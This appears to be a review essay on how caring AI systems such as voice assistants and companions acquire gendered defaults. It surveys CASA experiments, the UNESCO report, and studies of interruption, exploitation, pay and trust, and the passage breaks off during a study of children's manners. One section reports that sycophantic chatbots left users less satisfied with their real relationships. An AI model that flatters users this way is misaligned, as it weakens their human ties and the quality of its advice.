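# Designing caring AI without gendered defaults: adjustable roles, shared caregiving and diverse households

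## How caring machines came to sound female

Relational AI is AI built for, or used in, a continuing relationship with a person. One example is Replika, a companion chatbot that some people talk to every day for years. Amazon's Alexa becomes another when an older man living alone relies on it for pill reminders and a morning greeting. Such systems comfort, remind and advise, and in some homes they help with the children. Most societies have long treated such care as women's work, and several of the best-known voice assistants launched with a woman's name and voice.

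A caring machine's affective role is the emotional part it plays for a user, such as friend, coach, carer, parent figure or partner. The same Replika software can be one person's friend and another's partner. A machine's persona is the name, voice, manner and backstory it presents to users. According to *I'd Blush if I Could*, a UNESCO report on gender and digital skills (West, Kraut and Chew, 2019), Google's designers imagined Google Assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had a history degree and liked kayaking. A gender cue is any feature that leads people to hear or read a machine as female or male, such as the name "Alexa", the pitch of Siri's voice or a chatbot's habit of calling its user "honey". A default is the setting a user gets without choosing anything, such as the voice of a new Echo speaker.

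A gendered caregiving default can tie care to women in two ways. The system may present itself as a caring woman. West and colleagues point to counselling chatbots, most of which had female names and pronouns even when they had no voice. The system may also treat its female users as the carers. For example, a family assistant might have both parents' phone numbers but send the reminder about a child's vaccination only to the mother. Giving that assistant a male voice would not fix the problem.

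### Computers as social actors

Gender cues in machines matter if people respond to them, and experiments in the 1990s by Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues suggested that they do. Their thesis, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA), holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers have no feelings.

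An early experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Students took a lesson from a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching, and afterwards they rated it. Students who entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them averaged 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room averaged 4.5, though each group had only ten students. People likewise usually speak more kindly about an interviewer when that interviewer is the one asking.

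Nass, Moon and Green (1997) gave 40 participants computers with voice output and removed every suggestion of gender except the voice. A tutor computer taught one lesson on computers and technology and another on love and relationships, and a separate computer praised the tutor's performance aloud. Participants rated a female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships than a male-voiced one, and less informative about technology. They also found praise more convincing when it came in a male voice. In interviews afterwards, they all said that the voice had made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous. Their ratings had differed by voice, however, so a designer who only asks users whether the voice matters to them may well get the wrong answer.

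It is less clear that the effect survives today. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share data, so the participants may have been polite on both machines.

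Jones and Zellou loosely repeated the 1997 gender experiment in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), teaching 85 Californian students the same two topics through an app with modern synthetic voices. The gender of the voice had no effect on what the students remembered, or on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likable they found the app. But they rated voices with a Spanish accent lower on competence, knowledge and helpfulness, so they were still judging a machine by a human stereotype. The study used a single sample of students, mostly women. It also had no second computer giving praise, which leaves part of the 1997 result untested.

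Findings from desktops and tutoring apps also don't settle whether CASA applies to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it still should, because chatbots are new and transmit richer social cues than a desktop computer could. This is still an expectation rather than a result. For now, it seems fair to assume that a female voice can trigger a stereotype, but not that it always will.

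### Four assistants and the reasons for their voices

Companies chose female voices long before smartphones. The MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks* describes an editorial by a writer named Leveen about products such as talking supermarket scanners and vending machines. Higher-pitched voices took up more data on the microchip and so cost more, but developers paid for them because of market research. In most of that research, mainly professional men reported their assumptions about gender roles. An executive at National Semiconductor said the male voice had sounded "just a little bit strange" in a scanner.

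Companies often chose a male or female voice according to the task. According to West and colleagues, Japanese brokerage firms used an automated female voice to read out share prices and a male voice to confirm trades. Car navigation systems, which give orders, almost always had male voices.

The four assistants that made talking to a device ordinary were released between 2011 and 2016. West and colleagues collected their release dates and the words company representatives used to describe their personalities.

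| Assistant | Release | Voice at launch | Male option (as of 2019) | Company's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | October 2011 | Female in the US, Australia and Germany; male in the UK and France | Since June 2013 | "spunky without being sharp" |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | April 2014 | Female | None | "supportive, helpful, friendly, empathetic" |
| Alexa (Amazon) | November 2014 | Female | None | "smart, humble, sometimes funny" |
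| Google Assistant | November 2016 | Female | Since October 2017 | "humble, it's helpful, a little playful" |

The table differs from West and colleagues on Siri, which they list as female-only at release. *Why Are Computer Voices Female?* (Potter, 2011) reported in the month of the launch that Siri was "a guy" in France and the UK, and Engadget's *Why is Siri female (in the US at least)?* (2011) reported the same split. This matters because a company that chooses a male voice for the UK and a female voice for the US cannot be relying on a universal human preference.

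Apple did not return Potter's messages about the choice, and eight years later West and colleagues still knew of no detailed account from the company. An Amazon representative, however, told Business Insider that the company's research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. For Google and Microsoft, West and colleagues mostly describe how writers invented the characters. They add that a second voice was expensive and difficult to build, which helps to explain why the male options came late but not why the first voice was a woman's.

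Nass told Potter he thought Apple's choice of voice came down to "expertise versus caring". People take a male voice to be the better teacher of technology, he said, but Apple wanted to seem likable and easy to use. He also argued that it is easier to find a female voice that everyone likes, and that babies attend more to female voices. In support, Potter cites research in which fetal heartbeats slowed when researchers played a recording of the mother reading a poem, and sped up when anyone else read it. Because the slowing was specific to the mother's voice, it is weak evidence about women's voices in general.

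According to IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana*, Karl MacDorman's team at Indiana University found that both women and men said they preferred female synthetic voices, which they described as "warmer". West and colleagues cite the same study as showing that people like a female voice when it is being helpful and a male voice when it makes authoritative statements. They conclude that the preference, if it exists, has less to do with sound than with the association between women and assistance. If they are right, the companies' market research was accurate enough, but much of what it measured was the stereotype of women as assistants.

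### *I'd Blush if I Could*

The Skills Coalition of EQUALS, a partnership of governments and organisations that promotes gender balance in technology, released the UNESCO report on 22 May 2019. Its title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. Most of the report deals with digital education, but one of its two "think pieces" covers voice assistants and became a standard reference for the case against female defaults.

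West and colleagues begin with a 2017 test by the news site Quartz, which found that four voice assistants mostly met sexual insults with jokes, thanks or evasion. Alexa answered one insult with "Well thanks for the feedback". By April 2019 Apple had changed Siri's answer to the same insult to "I don't know how to respond to that", which West and colleagues regard as flatter but no less submissive.

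They next argue that an assistant that sounds like a woman repeatedly pairs a woman's voice with obedience, because it obeys curt commands at any hour and in any tone. They cite Calvin Lai, a researcher on unconscious bias, who holds that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. In Lai's view, the more a culture equates women with assistants, the more people will see real women as assistants and penalise those who do not behave like assistants. This is a claim about carry-over, in which dealing with a machine changes how people think of or treat other people.

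West and colleagues expected the problem to grow once assistants could express emotion and keep people company, because users might come to believe that women have "endless reserves of emotional understanding and patience" and no emotional needs of their own. This passage is the part of the report most relevant to today's AI companions.

One explanation for why caring machines came to sound female is that men held two thirds to three quarters of the jobs at the companies that made them. On this account, the companies more likely overlooked the issue than acted out of prejudice.

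What assistants said is well documented, but the evidence for carry-over is much thinner and rests largely on expert opinion, press essays and a parent's blog post about a child's manners. One survey in the report shows how weak some of this evidence is. West and colleagues write that, of the people who offered a name when asked for a female technology leader, a quarter said Siri or Alexa. But only 8.3% of respondents had said they could name one, and only half of those then did, so the quarter comes to about one respondent in a hundred. West and colleagues seem aware of the gap. One of their 18 recommendations is to study whether gendered assistants change how men and women behave, online and offline, with particular attention to children.

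The recommendation that most directly concerns designers is to stop making assistants female by default. A device already asks its new owner for a language and a time zone, and West and colleagues wanted it to ask for a voice too, without labels such as "cheerful" for the woman and "assertive" for the man. Samsung had used almost exactly those labels for its assistant Bixby before withdrawing them. Other recommendations for the product itself were to:

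- answer sexual demands flatly, with "no" or "that is not appropriate";
- announce at the start of a conversation that the speaker is a machine;
- explore a "machine gender" that is neither obviously male nor obviously female.

A prototype already existed for the last of these. A coalition led by a communications agency had released Q that March. Q is a gender-ambiguous synthetic voice, tuned so that listeners disagree on whether it is female or male. It speaks between 145 and 175 Hz, and its makers had tested it on more than 4,000 people.

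Simply offering a second voice may not be enough, because the report found that companies' male and female versions differed in wording as well as sound. The male scripts used more exact quantities, while the female ones used more personal pronouns and more phrases like "a few". Focus groups found a male voice reading the female script unsettling and untrustworthy.

### Voices and personas in 2026

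Alexa is no longer female-only. Alexa+, the version that runs on generative AI, has four masculine and four feminine voices, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. The default still appears to be a woman's voice, and Amazon's announcement of Alexa+ still calls the assistant "she". A column on ArcaMax described the new default as female, faster and "perkier" than the old Alexa, and tentatively identified it as "Feminine 1, upbeat". An enhanced version of the old voice is available as "Feminine 2, relaxed", according to Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*. The same page says that a change of voice applies to only one device, so a family with speakers in three rooms has to make the change three times. Users can also set a personality style separately from the voice, so a warm manner no longer has to come with a feminine sound.

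Apple has gone further by asking new users, since iOS 14.5, to pick Siri's voice during set-up. Previously, American users got a woman's voice automatically. The choice has since widened to seven American and four British voices in the fifth beta of iOS 27, in August 2026, with adjustable pace and expressivity on newer iPhones, as reported in MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026).

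Offering male and female voices in equal numbers does not mean listeners will perceive them equally. Developers can now license ready-made voices from companies such as ElevenLabs, whose library includes equal numbers of male and female flirtatious personas. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked 120 listeners to choose adjectives for ten of the library's voices, six of them flirtatious. Listeners more often chose dominant and positive words for the male voices, and submissive and sexualised words for the female ones. When the flirtatious voices read a neutral text, the share of sexualised adjectives fell from 46% to 18% for the male voices, but only from 57% to 36% for the female ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs explain the difference. None of these voices was designed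 for a carer, but the result shows that a persona can still sound gendered when its words are neutral.

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts the young, compliant feminine persona of many voice assistants with text chatbots, which users often assume are male when technical competence and authority are prominent. In October 2026, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 American adults hold short typed conversations with language models (*A Cracked Mirror*, 2026). The researchers told each model how masculine or feminine to be, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants rated their impressions on the same scale. Models told to be feminine wrote longer replies, with words like "aww" and "sweetie", which some participants found warm and others infantilising. Participants gave models told to be neither masculine nor feminine an average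 rating of 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. Fadaei and colleagues warn against treating that figure as a baseline, because even those models had an instruction about gender, which an ordinary chatbot may not have.

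## How people treat assistants that sound female or male

Listeners who choose adjectives for a voice or rate a computer tutor are reporting opinions, and how people treat an assistant can be quite different. For example, someone may call a female voice warm and still talk over it. Several research groups have therefore measured how often people interrupt, exploit, underpay or distrust a machine that seems female, compared with one that seems male. The results are more mixed than the public debate suggests. Most come from shopping, office work and games, so a designer of caring systems has to judge how far each result applies to care.

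### Sexual insults and the replies to them

After Quartz's 2017 test, companies rewrote many of their assistants' replies to sexual insults. Chin and Robison of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, repeated the test in 2020 and found that all four assistants rejected such remarks more firmly. Siri, for example, regularly declined to answer. People seem to approve of refusals. When Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate replies to abuse, polite refusal consistently scored well.

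In the Quartz test and its repetition, the testers supplied the insults themselves, so they learned how assistants reply to abuse but not how often users abuse them or whether a female voice makes users do it more. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, write that a feminine default invites harassment, citing earlier research. To show that the voice is responsible, researchers would have to compare the abuse directed at two versions of one assistant that differ only in voice. Records of real use from the 2010s can't easily settle this, because nearly all the best-known assistants had female voices in their largest markets. A user who insulted Alexa might have been reacting to its female voice, to the fact that it was a machine, or to a mistake such as playing the wrong song.

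Designers can write a decent reply to abuse before anyone has compared voices, because a flat refusal suits a masculine or neutral voice as well as a feminine one. But only experiments that vary the voice can show whether changing it reduces abuse.

### Talking over an assistant that has made a mistake

Mahmood and Huang, of Johns Hopkins University, ran an experiment of this kind on ordinary rudeness. They built a mock smart speaker and told participants it was a prototype. In fact, an experimenter behind a partition chose the speaker's replies from a menu, a method called "Wizard of Oz".

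The analysis covered 40 participants, 21 women and 19 men, with an average age of 26. Each participant did six shopping tasks with six assistants, which had neutral names such as Galaxy and Mist and spoke in a feminine, masculine or gender-ambiguous voice. During each task the assistant misheard one of the five items on the list, for instance taking "flour" for "flower". It got the item right on the second attempt, then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Each participant experienced all six combinations of voice and remedy. Two coders went through the videos and counted interruptions, smiles, frowns and other reactions.

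Mahmood and Huang found that men interrupted the assistant during its mistake in 19.8% of trials, and women in 9.6%. Men interrupted more often than women whatever the voice, and the gender of the voice made no detectable difference (p = .435). A popular retelling, in which men interrupted the feminine voice in particular, is therefore wrong.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of voice. After Mahmood and Huang dropped the trials in which people had missed the error, 231 remained, with about 21 interruptions by men and 12 by women, calculated from the percentages. That is about 11 interruptions for each of the three voices, so only a very large difference between voices would have shown up. Even the gap between men and women is imprecise. The odds of a man interrupting were about 2.3 times a woman's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.9.

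Voice did affect men's facial expressions and gestures. Excluding reactions to the error itself, men averaged 1.08 non-verbal reactions per task with a feminine voice and 0.53 with a masculine one. With assistants that apologised, the figures were 1.47 and 0.61. Mahmood and Huang say men reacted more socially to apologetic feminine assistants, and their abstract calls this a preference. "Preference" may be too strong, since the coders counted frowns and shaken heads along with smiles and nods. One man gave the feminine assistants two nods, a smile and a frown, and the masculine ones a single frown. He was more engaged with the feminine voices, but it is less clear that he liked them more.

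Participants in Mahmood and Huang's study rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5), and the two did not differ significantly in warmth. The researchers had expected the ratings to follow the stereotype, with masculine voices seeming more competent and feminine voices warmer. They suspect that people see shopping as a supportive, domestic task and expect women to be good at it. The voice's gender had no overall effect on how satisfied people were with the way the assistant handled its error, whether they answered the apology or offer, or how often they interrupted at other moments.

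The study made several comparisons on most of its dozen measures, so one or two of the positive results could easily be due to chance. The finding that men reacted more strongly to the feminine voice needs to be replicated in a larger group before anyone designs around it.

At other points in the task, men interrupted an assistant that apologised half as often as one that offered credit (0.17 against 0.34 times per task), and Mahmood and Huang suggest using apologies to encourage politeness. The suggestion is awkward for a female-voiced carer, because frequent apologies would bring back some of the deference that West and colleagues objected to in assistants that sound like women. Participants were also more satisfied with the credit than with the apology.

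### Exploiting a partner labelled female

An interruption can mean impatience, excitement or contempt. Economic games give a clearer measure because each choice affects what the players earn. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 100, leaving the other worse off. Players received a cash bonus based on their points, which averaged £3.91.

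The 402 participants, recruited online in the UK in July 2023, each played ten rounds with ten different partners. The first two partners were a "human" and a "bot". The other eight were humans or bots who identified as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. All the partners were simulated and made random choices. The gender label was an icon and text, with no voice. Participants read that the bots, after learning the game, had to pick a gender to identify with.

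Before seeing any result, participants also predicted what their partner would do. By combining the prediction with the choice, Bazazi and colleagues sorted every decision into one of four motives:

- **Mutually beneficial cooperation:** the player cooperates and expects the partner to do the same.
- **Exploitation:** the player expects the partner to cooperate and defects anyway.
- **Mutual defection:** the player defects and expects the partner to defect too.
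- **Unconditional or irrational cooperation:** the player cooperates despite expecting the partner to defect.

People exploited a partner when they defected while expecting the partner to cooperate. With female-labelled partners, people defected in 41.4% of games and expected cooperation in 48.6% of those, so they exploited the partner in about 20% of these games. The figures below pool human and AI partners.

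| Partner's label | Games in which people defected | Defections that were exploitation | Exploitation as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 41.4% | 48.6% | 20% |
| Male | 60.3% | 18.4% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 44.8% | 22% |
| No gender | 51.4% | 36.7% | 19% |

People exploited female-labelled partners about as often as non-binary partners and those with no gender. In Bazazi and colleagues' tests, only the male label differed from the rest, and people exploited male-labelled partners less often. They still defected against male-labelled partners more than against anyone else, but mostly because they expected them to defect. Under this definition, defection counts as exploitation only when the person trusts the partner to cooperate.

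On these figures, replacing a "female" bot with a genderless one would lower exploitation by only about one percentage point. Relabelling the bot as male would lower it further, but only by making people more suspicious of the bot, which is undesirable when it reminds someone to take medicine.

People cooperated most with female-labelled partners and least with male-labelled ones, whether the partner was a bot or a supposed human. They cooperated with female-labelled bots in 55.0% of games, with male-labelled bots in 40.3%, with non-binary bots in 47.5% and with bots of no gender in 48.5%. With supposed humans, the rates were 62.2% for those labelled female, 39.1% for male, 52.5% for non-binary and 49.0% for no gender.

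*Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a statement from LMU, one of the universities involved, emphasises that people exploited female-labelled AI more than female-labelled humans, in about 24% of games against 16%. Exploitation of male-labelled partners rose by just as much, from about 7% with humans to 15% with bots. Exploitation was therefore about eight percentage points higher with AI than with humans for both of these labels, and about nine points higher with female-labelled than male-labelled partners, whether human or AI. These figures don't suggest that people exploit female-labelled AI more than the two effects added together would predict.

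Bazazi and colleagues also write in their abstract that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. But in their supplementary figures, participants defected out of distrust less often with male-labelled bots (about 45% of games) than with male-labelled humans (about 54%).

As with the interruptions, men generally treated the machines somewhat worse than women did. Men exploited female-labelled bots in about 30% of games and women in about 20%. With male-labelled bots, the figures were about 18% and 13%. A designer who tests a system only on women may therefore underestimate the problem.

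The pattern is similar between people. Bazazi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 272 studies of human players, which found no overall difference in how much men and women cooperate. In most studies, participants did not know their partner's gender. In the few where they did, both men and women cooperated more with women.

Bazazi and colleagues infer that giving an AI a gender can make people more cooperative, but this hopeful conclusion is weaker than it looks. Earlier studies found that people cooperate much less with AI than with humans, while in this study the overall gap was small (49% against 52%) and not statistically significant. However, people also cooperated with bots that had no gender about as often as with humans who had none, so something else about the study may explain the small gap. A bot that says it "does not identify with any gender" may also already seem more human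 than a plain program, because that is still a statement about identity.

The sample is ten times the size of Mahmood and Huang's, and the difference between the female and male labels is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a label isolates the idea of gender from pitch, accent and manner of speech, so it only partly tests how people would respond to a voice. Participants also saw eight labels in quick succession, so some may have guessed what the researchers were studying. They met each partner only once and had no reason to stay on good terms with it, whereas a pill reminder has no points to lose and its user will hear it again the next day. The expectation behind participants' choices, that a partner labelled female will cooperate, could plausibly carry over to such a product.

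Users may also assign a gender to an assistant that was designed without one. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people perceived ChatGPT as male by default, but as female when the researchers highlighted abilities such as emotional support. A chatbot built to comfort people may therefore seem female even without a female voice or name.

### Paying male and female avatars for the same work

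In October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick published a paper in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* reporting a pay gap between AI assistants. According to Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, 189 people did work tasks in a virtual-reality office with help from an AI assistant. The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, a faceless desktop robot, or a human-like avatar that sat beside the participant and looked either male ("Johan") or female ("Johanna"). All versions used the same underlying technology. Participants then received real money to divide between themselves and the assistant.

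In Landymore's account, Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan for the same work. Bhutia's *AI Gender Bias* (2026) instead reports that Johan received 10.25% more, which would mean Johanna received about 9.3% less. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) gives the rounded figure and adds that people tended to trust the male-presenting agents more. The two versions differ only slightly, but the figure is worth checking against the paper before quoting it to a decimal place.

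Software can't spend money, so participants who gave coins away lost them without benefiting anyone. The payment works more like a rating that costs something to give, which makes it better evidence than a free rating. Participants also said that the assistant's gender did not matter to them and that they preferred AI that was clearly not human, but they paid the human-like and male-looking assistants more. The students in the 1997 tutor experiment by Nass and colleagues had been equally sure that a computer's voice made no difference.

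Whether gender alone caused the gap is less clear. Participants also found Johanna less human-like than Johan, and they generally paid human-like assistants more than the robot or the chatbot, so Johanna may have been paid less partly because people found her avatar less convincing. Other research doesn't suggest that female personas seem less human. Mahmood and Huang's participants rated the feminine voice as *more* human-like than the masculine one (3.36 against 2.96 out of 5), and Bazazi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same of female bots. The Johan and Johanna study used only one avatar of each gender, so it can't separate the effect of gender from differences in face, movement or timing. Earlier work at the University of Zurich (UZH) used avatars with the same names. In that work, the management researcher van Zelderen found that human traits made people value an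 AI co-worker's contribution more, and UZH reported that Johanna took two or three seconds to answer.

To separate gender from these other differences, a company would need several male and several female avatars that people had already rated as equally lifelike.

### Trust and the type of task

The pay study was set in an office, where women, even as avatars, may fare worse than they would in a nursery. Videira and DeAndrea (2026) tested whether the task matters in a study published in August, *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine...* They had people evaluate assistants that appeared female or male while doing a stereotypically feminine or masculine task, and measured credibility, defined as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

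Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants they perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. If this holds at home, a very feminine assistant would gain credibility when it comforts a child and lose it when it explains how to fix the boiler, while a masculine one would be about equally credible at both. Home assistants do many kinds of tasks, so the credibility of a strongly feminine persona would probably depend on which ones its users ask for. A counter-stereotypical persona, such as a male-sounding nursery helper, would lack the advantage of a very feminine one, but this evidence suggests it would be no less credible with children than on other tasks.

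The result depends on how feminine the assistant seemed to each participant, and two people can hear the same assistant differently. People who find an assistant "very feminine" may also have stronger views about which jobs suit women. If so, the result would partly reflect differences between users, and changing the voice would have less effect than the figures suggest.

Mahmood and Huang reviewed earlier research on trust and found mixed results. Some of the findings fit the idea that people prefer an assistant whose gender matches its task. In a study of home automation, Damen and Toh (2019) found that people trusted a feminine assistant more at home and a masculine one more in an office. Goodman and Mayhorn (2023) found that people trusted feminine voices more when health was at stake. Other researchers found that people preferred a masculine chatbot to recommend practical products, such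 as headphones for work, and a feminine one to recommend things bought for pleasure, such as drawing supplies.

Lee, Kavya and Lasser (2021) found no gender bias when people used Siri for practical tasks, such as looking up facts and doing sums, or for jokes. Participants did tend to trust a voice of their own gender more, and women were more sceptical than men whichever voice they heard. Jones and Zellou's tutoring experiment also found no effect of voice gender on learning or on ratings of the app. In a study with robots, men gave more money to a robot with a female voice, while women showed no preference.

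These null results deserve as much weight as the positive ones because Siri and a tutoring app are closer to everyday products than a bot that announces its gender before a game. But a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. Mahmood and Huang's experiment, for example, had only about 11 interruptions per voice. Overall, the results suggest that the gender of a voice sometimes affects trust, usually in the direction of the stereotype for the task, and that the effect is small or unstable enough for well-run studies to miss.

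Goodman points out in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* that consumer assistants disproportionately sound like young women. An apparent preference for feminine voices could therefore be partly a preference for young voices, or for the kind of voice people already know from Siri and Alexa. People might respond quite differently, for better or worse, to an AI carer that sounds like an older woman.

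Adding a face to an assistant may matter more than changing its voice. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) compared AI managers presented only in text with ones that also had a picture. Pictures introduced a gender bias that was absent with text, even though the managers were equally competent. A male appearance was not always an advantage when people had to make sense of a manager's decisions about rewards. A team that adds a human face to a text-based carer should therefore test the two versions separately, because results from the text version may no longer apply.

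In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put people into teams of three under a randomly assigned manager, who picked the best performer. The manager was either human or AI and was presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. Participants showed no strong preference by gender at the start, and differences emerged only after the manager had given out the awards.

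An AI carer or companion will repeatedly refuse users' requests, correct them and sometimes take another family member's side. Mahmood and Huang's participants spent about 45 minutes in the laboratory, and Bazazi and colleagues' players met each partner for a single round. A company that tests a new voice only by asking people for their first-day impressions could find no gender difference, then see one after the assistant has refused requests from a few of them.

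## Whether habits learned with assistants carry over to people

The most serious objection to female defaults is that they teach users, especially children, to expect service and patience from women. West and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, based mostly on expert opinion, and others have repeated it since. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* quotes Vijeyarasa, who argues that female voices and deferential replies "create a permissive environment for gendered aggression".

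The objection combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people stereotype the machine, for instance by expecting a female-sounding speaker to be patient. Researchers can test this just by varying the voice and recording how people rate or treat the device, as Mahmood and Huang did when they counted interruptions. The second is that the machine strengthens the stereotype in its users. To test this, researchers have to measure what users believe about women and men before and after they use it. The third is that users then treat women differently. To test that, researchers have to observe how users behave towards real women and men, because a device might make someone curt with everybody.

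Someone could easily stereotype a machine without treating people any differently. A man may speak rudely to Alexa because he thinks of it as a servant, yet be as polite as ever to his wife. Children do notice a machine's gender. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes a study in which children's play with robots was "gender-segregated" in the same way as their play with other children. But we can't tell from this what they learned about girls from the robots.

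Accounts also differ on how habits would carry over from assistants to people. This might happen through practice, if people who get used to giving orders to a woman's voice go on to give orders to women. If people instead learn gender roles by watching who does what, the effect might come from exposure, and a machine that breaks the stereotype would weaken it. Or little may carry over, because users distinguish machines from people.

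### What children learn from watching

The best evidence for exposure is an experiment with cartoons. Song-Nichols and Young (2020), in *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, showed 45 children aged six to eight a film of about 90 seconds with three female robots. Twenty-four children saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist. The other 21 saw a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, who liked cheerleading, baking and knitting. Before and after the film, each child answered 36 questions about who should do various jobs and activities, such as whether only men, only women, or both should be florists.

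Both groups began by giving stereotyped answers to 46% of the questions. The share fell to 41% in the group that watched the counter-stereotypical film and rose to 52% in the group that watched the stereotypical one, a change of about two answers per child in each direction. The odds of a stereotyped answer fell by 28% in the first group (95% confidence interval 9% to 43%) and rose by 45% in the second. Their answers still diverged when Song-Nichols and Young left out the jobs and activities that a child had seen on screen, so the children were not just repeating the film.

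This is fairly direct evidence that a gendered machine can strengthen or weaken a stereotype, at least for a few minutes. The children never talked to a robot. They took the second test straight after the film, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Song-Nichols and Young accept that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect.

Other studies suggest that the counter-example to a stereotype matters more than the robot. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) found that messages such as "boys like dolls" weakened children's stereotypes about toys. The World Economic Forum's *How TV is having a positive effect on children's perception of gender* (2018) describes another study, which used the television series *Annedroids*. In the series, an android called PAL explores girlhood and boyhood and decides to be neither. Song-Nichols and Young report that watching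 less than three minutes of it reduced children's stereotyping of jobs and activities.

None of these studies tested a male-sounding carer. Song-Nichols and Young showed female robots in men's jobs, and PAL has no gender. A male-sounding nursery helper would challenge a different belief, that men don't do care. The message about boys and dolls comes closest to this, and it seems reasonable to expect a male-sounding carer to work the same way.

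A robot can challenge gender stereotypes without losing people's trust. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviews work by Winkle and colleagues, who found that using a robot to subvert gender norms can make it more credible. In a later study, people's first impressions of a robot were the same whether it looked male or female. Their impressions changed after they watched it challenge a stereotype, and the change depended on the gender of the robot, the person it was talking to and the viewer. These results concern opinions of the robot, so they don't show that viewers became less sexist.

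*Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) reports an experiment with adults. They played a game in which they could search for a prize themselves or leave it to an assistant called Jennifer, Charles or just "Virtual Assistant". Everyone encountered a good and a poor version of their assistant, in random order. They then took a short test that uses reaction speeds to detect whether someone associates women or men with pleasant words. Among those assigned Jennifer, participants who encountered the good version first were 46 percentage points more likely to favour women on this test than those who encountered the poor version first. Among those assigned Charles, participants who encountered the good version first were 47 points less likely to favour women.

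Those shifts are very large for a change in the order of two ten-round blocks, and the assistant with no gender produced a shift of 42 points in women's favour. The result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Even then, it would concern how strongly people associate women with pleasant words, not whether they expect women to serve them.

### What people practise

*How Human is AI?* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that practice with assistants carries over to people. In one part of the experiment, some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor performance and others encouraged it to feel proud. Both groups then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had admitted overlooking a required test in a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion (an average score of 2.21, against 1.38), a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. However, they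 may simply have still been angry when they wrote. To show a habit, the researchers would have to ask for the email days later.

Companion apps give people much more practice, and researchers have begun to follow their users over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study of a representative American sample. In that study, users of sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

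This resembles West and colleagues' fear that users would come to expect endless patience from women, but the experiments varied the AI's sycophancy, not its apparent gender. The interviews in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) are consistent with the experiments. Users of AI partners tended to compare real partners with the AI, three participants described avoiding social interaction, and one had become less tolerant of real friends. If a companion's persona is a woman who never gets tired or annoyed, its user's girlfriend could plausibly suffer most from the comparison. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign users female or male personas and then survey the users' partners.

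*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which users became less lonely than people who got no intervention, and felt more connected to their university. It also cites a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month panel study among research raising concerns that companions damage social skills or replace human company. Neither the trial nor the panel study had a non-AI comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of any change the AI caused.

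### Keeping machines and people apart

The most useful study of children's manners supports both the idea that habits practised with agents carry over to people and the idea that children treat the two differently. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had 22 children aged five to ten chat with a tablet-based agent that a hidden researcher controlled. The agent told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. All the children learned to do this. Then a second agent, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher each slowed their speech in turn, without mentioning the word. Parents repeated the test at home, ideally within a day.

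| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second agent | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

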